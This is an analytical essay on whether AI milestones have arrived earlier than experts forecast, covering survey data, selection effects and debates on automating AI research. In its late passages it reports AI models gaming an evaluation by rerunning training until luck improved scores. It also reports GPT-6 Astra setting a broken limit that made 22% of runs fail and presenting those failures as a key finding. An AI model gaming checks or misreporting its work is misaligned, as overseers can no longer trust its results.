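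Forecasters can allow for the effort that laboratories put into a benchmark. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey did this for SWE-bench Verified, and according to Epoch AI, the median forecast for that benchmark was too high. Training for a test makes AI reach a milestone earlier than forecast only if forecasters underestimate the effect of that training. Hypermind's participants probably did so in 2021, when no laboratory had yet made a serious attempt at MATH.

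Leaked questions are also unlikely to explain olympiad gold. The contest has new problems every year, and mathematicians marked the proofs. Choosing a contest with definite answers may still have favoured AI, but the forecasters knew which contest they were forecasting.

### One forecast against the best of many systems

Most benchmark questions are about the best score by any system. That score depends on both the model's ability and luck, so a forecaster who imagines one typical model will tend to forecast too low.

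The effect is large on small tests. On the 15 hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems, a model with the 14% success rate that LEAP's experts expected would have had about a 5% chance of matching GPT-5.2's score of five. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one matched it. The experts' error may therefore be much smaller than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

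Luck matters far less on larger tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so if ten models each had a true score of 80%, luck would put the best result only about three points higher. MATH is larger still, so luck cannot explain much of the nearly 38-point gap between forecast and score in 2022.

Critics can also choose which forecasts to quote. Quoting only the XPT superforecasters on olympiad gold makes the result look four bits more surprising than quoting only the Manifold traders.

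### Several early arrivals can be one surprise

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 accounts for five early arrivals on Alexander's list, so counting them as five separate errors counts one system five times. GPT-4 similarly set the 2023 records on both MATH and MMLU. From September 2024, training models to reason at length raised scores in mathematics, science and programming together.

Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with scores on the three other benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five depend on the same underlying capability. A standard formula for averages gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the errors on n forecasts have an average correlation of r with one another, they provide about as much evidence as this many independent errors:

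n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, or 3.6 if the correlation is 0.2. Nobody seems to have estimated this correlation for AI milestones, so these values are only illustrations. With a correlation of 0.5, the four XPT questions are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. That would weaken the evidence for the domain experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' from odds of about 65 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

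Correlation makes runs of early or late arrivals more common, though it does not itself make milestones arrive early. Suppose the 100 milestones in the earlier example arrive in ten groups of ten, each group all at once. The expected number after four years is still 24, but 40 or more would arrive about one time in five, even with perfect forecasts. If the milestones were independent, 40 arrivals would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too late.

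The late milestones also share causes. Folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and washing dishes all require robots to handle objects, so failures at all three are weaker evidence of slow progress than three unrelated failures would be.

### Effects that hide early arrivals

Strict rules can delay or prevent a resolution. Dillon describes a question where a system had met the technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. The Metaculus question on Millennium Prize problems also depends on journal publication. On other questions in Dillon's sample, progress fell short of the forecast apparently because nobody had tried the task, as with Angry Birds and the other abandoned games on the 2016 list.

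Laboratories may also have unpublished results. Levermore counted only public successes and therefore considered the total of ten tasks by February 2023 "probably conservative". An unpublished success can make an early arrival look late, but an unpublished failure changes nothing, because the task looks undone whether or not the failure is published.

Benchmarks also fall out of use once AI does well on them. According to Sarma and colleagues, this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. A question such as the one on APPS can then stay open after AI has probably gained the ability. A benchmark's maximum score limits how large an underestimate can look, as it did on MATH.

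Dropping old predictions can also hide slow progress, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* did by leaving *AI 2027*'s mid-2025 benchmark predictions out of its grading. Failing to resolve forecasting questions can hide either kind of result. In 2021, the person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would soon be resolved. Eighteen months later they were still unresolved, and Dillon's analysis doesn't include their outcomes.

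AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that collections of forecasts lean towards early dates because most of the forecasters work on AI and tend to be optimistic about it. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of AI researchers, and researchers made 29 of the 41 individual predictions since 2000 in one dataset. AI Impacts expected this to make the combined forecasts too early by decades. The argument is mainly about human-level AI, so it may not apply to forecasts of a benchmark score two years away. If it does, the XPT result is harder to explain, because the domain experts underestimated AI on all four questions despite any such optimism.

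### Lists that nobody could choose afterwards

If early arrival were universal, it would also appear on lists that people wrote in advance and then graded in full. It appears on some of them:

| List | What the forecasts implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI's 2016 tasks, scored in February 2023 | About 9 of 32 achieved | 10 achieved |
| Dillon's yes-or-no Metaculus questions, scored in July 2021 | About 17 of 41 developments | 11 |
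| Open Philanthropy's Metaculus questions, scored in June 2023 | Average position of 50% | 44%, but 63% on benchmarks |
| Hypermind's four benchmarks, June 2022 | 2 of 4 above the median | 3, two of them above the 90% range |
| AI Digest's five benchmarks, end of 2025 | 2 or 3 of 5 above the median | 4, two of them only just |
| *AI 2027*'s numerical predictions for 2025 | 100% of the scenario's pace | About 65% |

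The last row comes from AI Futures Project, whose members expected unusually fast progress, and it shows that AI can fall behind a bold enough forecast. Another example is the State of AI Report, an investor's annual review that grades all its predictions for the following year. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23, or a third, as wrong. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can say whether 23 errors were too many.

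These lists rule out the claim that AI milestones always arrive early. Forecasts may still have been biased in some fields, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did on the 2016 list and in Open Philanthropy's questions. The lists also cover different periods, and the two oldest Metaculus sets contain nothing on research mathematics.

Writers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether AI has progressed faster than forecast, partly because they relied on different sets of questions. Planned Obsolescence concluded in 2023 that language models had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. Two years earlier, Dillon had examined a broader set of questions and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Lehmann shows how forecasts can look too cautious even when they are accurate, but makes no claim about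 how much of the surprise at AI is an illusion.

### What selection does not explain

Most of these objections don't apply to the Hypermind errors of 2022. Steinhardt fixed the benchmarks and dates in advance, so all four results count whether or not anyone retells them. If the 90% ranges had been accurate, each result would have had a 5% chance of landing above its range. The chance of two or more of the four doing so would have been about 1.4% if the results were independent, and 5% if they always moved together. Both calculations understate the error on MATH, where the score was far above the range.

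The XPT's low probabilities are also hard to explain by selection alone. One unlikely result could be chance, but the superforecasters gave low probabilities to the actual outcomes of all four AI questions. If the questions were independent, the probability of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts'. Correlation between the questions makes the combination more likely, but its probability can't exceed that of the least likely outcome, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

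The olympiad question entered the count only when AI won. Leaving it out raises those limits to 7.2% and 21.4%. Allowing for both selection and correlation could therefore make the experts' forecasts look acceptable, but the superforecasters' look poor even on these generous assumptions.

The 2016 list offers a similar check in mathematics. Levermore's table has four tasks with medians later than 2026: matching the best Putnam entrants, proving publishable theorems, writing a bestseller and translating a language unknown to humanity. The researchers gave each about a 7% to 10% chance within ten years, which implies about 0.4 successes by 2026. AI has probably achieved the two mathematical tasks, though the ruling on theorems is disputable. By the researchers' estimates, the probability of two or more successes was about 5% if the four tasks were independent, and still only about 7% if the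 two mathematical tasks were certain to arrive together. The forecasts determine which tasks belong to this group, so it includes failures as well as successes.

Counting the five ChatGPT milestones as one surprise removes much of the apparent evidence, but not all of it. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had given less than a 10% chance to eight of the nine tasks that Alexander counted as early. Even if they had given all 32 tasks a 10% chance, they would have expected only about three by then. Confusion over tasks that AI had already achieved can explain only some of the nine.

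In March 2023, Levermore found that AI was ahead of the researchers' forecasts in text and programming but behind them in games and robotics. Planned Obsolescence described the same pattern that year and predicted that many experts would "soon be surprised yet again". Olympiad gold and the Millennium Prize results came later in mathematics, a field close to the ones they had named, while household robots remained behind the 2016 forecasts. These earlier observations make it less likely, though still possible, that people single out mathematics and language only because AI turned out to do well there.

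## Whether early milestones justify shorter forecasts for transformative AI

Selection does not explain all of the low probabilities that forecasters gave to results in mathematics and language. Some people infer that transformative AI will also come sooner than forecast. Their argument has three premises:

1. Forecasts of AI milestones have been too slow.
2. Forecasts of transformative AI have the same fault.
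3. The milestones lie on the path to transformative AI, so reaching them early means that less of the path remains.

Few surveys ask about transformative AI directly, so most of the dates below are for HLMI or for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Whether milestone forecasts were too slow

Forecasts underestimated progress in mathematics but overestimated it in household robots and robotaxis, and Prieto's 69 Metaculus questions showed no overall bias. One argument for shortening the long-range forecasts is that transformative AI depends more on research and programming than on laundry folding or publication counts, so mathematics and programming deserve more weight. This argument is stronger for transformative AI than for HLMI, which has to do every task. The date of HLMI therefore depends on whichever ability comes last, and in late 2026 that looks more likely to be handling objects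 than proving theorems.

Forecasters may also have corrected the error already. If so, anyone who shortens a forecast made in 2026 because of mistakes made in 2022 is counting the same evidence twice. The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks for 2025, which suggests that some forecasters had adjusted. But LEAP's experts still underestimated AI on hard programming problems and on the Millennium Prize problems, so the correction was incomplete.

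A surprise can also be a reason to widen a forecast without moving it. Someone who was badly wrong about the MATH benchmark has learned that their picture of AI progress is unreliable. They should therefore assign more probability to both very early and very late arrival of transformative AI, and their median might hardly change. This is a good objection to shortening forecasts based on the record as a whole, where the errors went both ways, but it is much weaker within mathematics, where nearly all the large errors were in one direction.

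### A worked update

Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses about AI forecasts. Either the forecasts are unbiased, or all their waiting times are twice too long, so that an event forecast for ten years' time typically takes five. The XPT's domain experts gave olympiad gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6%. If their waiting times were twice too long, the right figure might have been 25%. After AI wins gold, the probability that the waiting times are too long becomes:

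(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.086) ≈ 74%

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 24 years away. If that forecast also doubled the true wait, the corrected median is 2035. But if forecasts are too late only for benchmarks and contests, even strong evidence of that error is no reason to move the HLMI median from 2047.

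Intermediate cases require a full probability curve. A constant yearly chance with a median of 24 years also gives about 10% by 2027, as the surveyed researchers did, so it fits both of their dates. Averaging that curve with one that is twice as fast gives these medians:

| Assumption | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|
| The error is confined to benchmarks | 2047 |
| 74% chance of the error, 50% chance that it carries over | 2041 |
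| 74% chance of the error, and it certainly carries over | 2037 |
| The error is certain and carries over | 2035 |

The starting odds affect the forecast more than olympiad gold does. Someone who began at even odds, and was sure that any error would carry over, would have had a median of about 2040 before the olympiad result. The gold result moves that median by only three years.

The 25% figure is also generous. If gold had been equally likely every year, halving the wait would have raised the probability from 8.6% to about 16%, and the update would have given 66% instead of 74%. The 25% figure makes sense only if the experts thought gold was becoming much more likely each year.

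One late milestone can reverse the update. The 2016 researchers gave robots a 90% chance of folding laundry as fast as a shop worker by mid-2026. If their waiting times were twice as long as they should have been, that date should have been mid-2021, and the chance that robots still couldn't do this in late 2026 would be perhaps 2%. If the forecasts were unbiased, that chance was about 9% without the year of grace. Adding this evidence cuts the probability that the waiting times were twice too long from 74% to about 39%.

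That figure is no more reliable than the 74%, since a different group made the laundry forecast and the task may already be feasible. But together, the two results are evidence against correcting every AI forecast by the same factor. It better fits the evidence to say that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in robotics. It remains unclear whether HLMI or transformative AI will arrive earlier than forecast, as in mathematics, or later, as in robotics.

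### Evidence on whether the error carries over

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. This only loosely tests whether short-run accuracy is related to beliefs about AI timing, because the tournament's long-run questions asked how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, not when powerful AI would arrive, and only four of the 38 questions used to measure accuracy were about AI.

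The AI questions alone offer a hint that accuracy on early milestones carries over to longer-range forecasts. The domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on all four questions, and they also thought it more likely that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. But a general optimism about technology, which made the experts less accurate on climate, could explain both results.

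In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the same people forecast both benchmark scores and the arrival of HLMI. Epoch AI compared those who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group's average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the second, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2 (higher is better). A gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

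In that comparison, 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so it can't show whether someone with a median forecast of 2060 would have done worse.

Epoch AI also points out that people may forecast a late date for HLMI because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, not because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. How well benchmarks measure this progress is a central disagreement between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who had publicly argued that AGI was decades away. High benchmark scores give someone with Erdil's view little reason to change a late forecast, but anyone who forecast a late date because they expected low scores should revise it.

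Barnett and Besiroglu lost the same bet on AI milestones but seem to have drawn different lessons from it. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, written by someone who had not heard the recording, reports that Barnett later expected transformative AI to drive substantial economic growth within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil, the other speaker, expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more. They disagreed about whether acting independently over long periods is a much harder problem for AI than specialised skill. Besiroglu presumably favoured the longer estimate, since he joined Erdil for the April 2025 interview in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

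### How the long-range forecasts moved

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only from 2061 to 2060. Their long-range forecasts changed much more in the next survey, in autumn 2023, which came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) also forecast "full automation of labour", the term it uses for every occupation being fully automatable.

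| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, but the two changes were almost the same relative to the time remaining. Researchers' expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation, a drop of a little over a third in both cases.

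The researchers changed their milestone forecasts much less than their HLMI forecasts. The 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year. With that shift, a task that was ten years away in 2022 would be about eight years away a year later, which shortens the wait by a fifth. The researchers therefore behaved as if recent surprises mattered even more for HLMI than for the milestones. This is evidence of how opinion responds to surprises, but not of whether the response was right.

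The choice of original forecast matters at least as much as any correction to it. Halving the 93-year wait for full automation gives about 2070, while halving the wait for HLMI gives 2035, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement. Asking researchers for years rather than probabilities also makes a factor-of-two difference for HLMI, as large as the whole error in the worked update. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

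LEAP collected newer AGI forecasts in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

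The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Including it and interpolating linearly between the experts' dates gives a 50% chance by about 2057. This looks later than ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI, even though HLMI must also do physical work, so the newer survey does not suggest that experts as a whole have moved towards very early dates. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, and the LEAP survey closed before AI proved the results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

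LEAP did measure a change in how much the panel expects AI to matter by 2040. It uses a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Over nine months, the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Most individual changes were small. Of the panellists who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

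On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, which is LEAP's closest equivalent to a forecast of transformative AI. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039. The panel apparently thinks AI could transform society before it can match strong professionals in every office job.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, moved his forecast much further than the LEAP panel did. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

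Patel bases his case on the nature of AI research rather than on a general tendency of forecasts to be too slow. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where progress comes from persistence and from combining known ideas to reach a goal that is easy to check. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Its main component, attention, was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

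The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while AI companies mainly want methods that work.

He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, daily coding-agent use among the top tenth of researchers by AI use rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. The OpenAI figure measures AI use rather than research results, and both companies were describing their own products.

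Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI that is good at AI research to fix this, because better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the method then spread to other subjects.

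Cindy Wu doubts that AI research is as easy to check as mathematics. She argues that much of the work is finding a measure of progress that an AI cannot game. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

A test by Epoch AI supports Wu's side for now. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol did better, achieving 15% of the paper's gain after Owen and Bye discounted a slower training process and improvements due to luck. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored better by chance.

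Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still did not match its results, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. The test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. The result is also compatible with METR's estimate, because AI that cannot complete a whole research project can still speed up human researchers by doing well-defined parts of it. Patel's date, however, depends on AI soon being able to complete whole projects.

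METR's own tests suggest that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving rapidly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Researchers may therefore struggle to tell from tests when AI is close to automating AI research.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a less technical reason for revising forecasts. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on which developments should alarm them, including AI solving Millennium Prize problems. He argues that now that "the wild prophecies have come true", they should change their minds instead of naming a new warning sign.

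Aaronson's colleagues could not have known which signs would come first, so selection is less of a problem here. But they gave no probabilities, and he is relying on his memory of what people used to say. They may also have chosen the sign because they assumed that only a very general intelligence could solve such problems. Chess had a similar reputation until a computer that could do little else beat the world champion. The comparison with chess has limits, since the models that did the 2026 proofs are general and also write software.

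### Erdil's later date

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, looked at the same achievements and gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded after Patel's change of mind, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an "intelligence explosion" before 2029. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%.

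Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop called a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI improves the methods of AI research, the improved AI finds still better methods, and the loop produces enormous gains without more chips or outside data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he finds the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

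Olympiad gold and the Millennium Prize results are only indirect evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. They make it more plausible that AI can come up with good research ideas, but a laboratory also has to test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If chips are the bottleneck, many more good ideas might speed up progress only a little.

Erdil's forecast has moved too. In April 2025, he and Besiroglu told Patel that they expected AGI to take another three decades. His median of 2040 for full automation is roughly 15 years earlier, if he means about the same thing by full automation and AGI. The 2025 interview also compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more mechanical power. On that view, even very capable AI would transform the economy only after many other changes.

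### Benchmarks, paid work and revenue

If the milestones lie on the path to transformative AI, systems that reach them should also become able to do ordinary jobs. Epoch AI tested this on its own work in October 2026 by having six models attempt 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

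The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. As Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), this does not mean the job is 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

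*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested newer models in November and that again none of the six met its standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Benchmark scores therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the two models did this work. If the two rounds of testing are comparable, the top score also rose by 17 points in about a month.

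The test may slightly understate progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the models will always appear to fail every remaining task. The test also covers only one small research organisation, whose work may be harder or easier to automate than most office work.

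Skill in mathematics does not fully carry over even to programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gaps are small, so the two abilities have clearly risen together, but the best model at mathematics is not necessarily the best at programming.

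Revenue suggests faster change than the work test does. The leading AI companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, far more than the AI Digest respondents expected. Epoch AI quotes Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as people who forecast early dates predict, but useful only as fast as those who forecast late dates predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this observation, with revenue as a possible exception.

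AI companies can earn high revenue even when their systems fail work tests, because customers will pay for a draft that they still have to correct. Revenue therefore shows that AI is useful, but not that it can replace the person who checks the draft. Revenue is still directly relevant to transformative AI, which is defined by its economic effects. By that standard, AI was far from transformative at the end of 2025, when the combined revenue of the three companies in the survey was less than 0.03% of world output.

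How near transformative AI seems also depends on how much of a job the definition includes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, where AGI means AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick notes that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of their many tasks. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and HLMI covers physical work as well. Someone could therefore agree with Mollick about Fable 5.2 and still expect HLMI in the 2040s.

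Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would reach some of the most overdue milestones on the 2016 list, but Erdil would still expect full automation to be more than a decade away.
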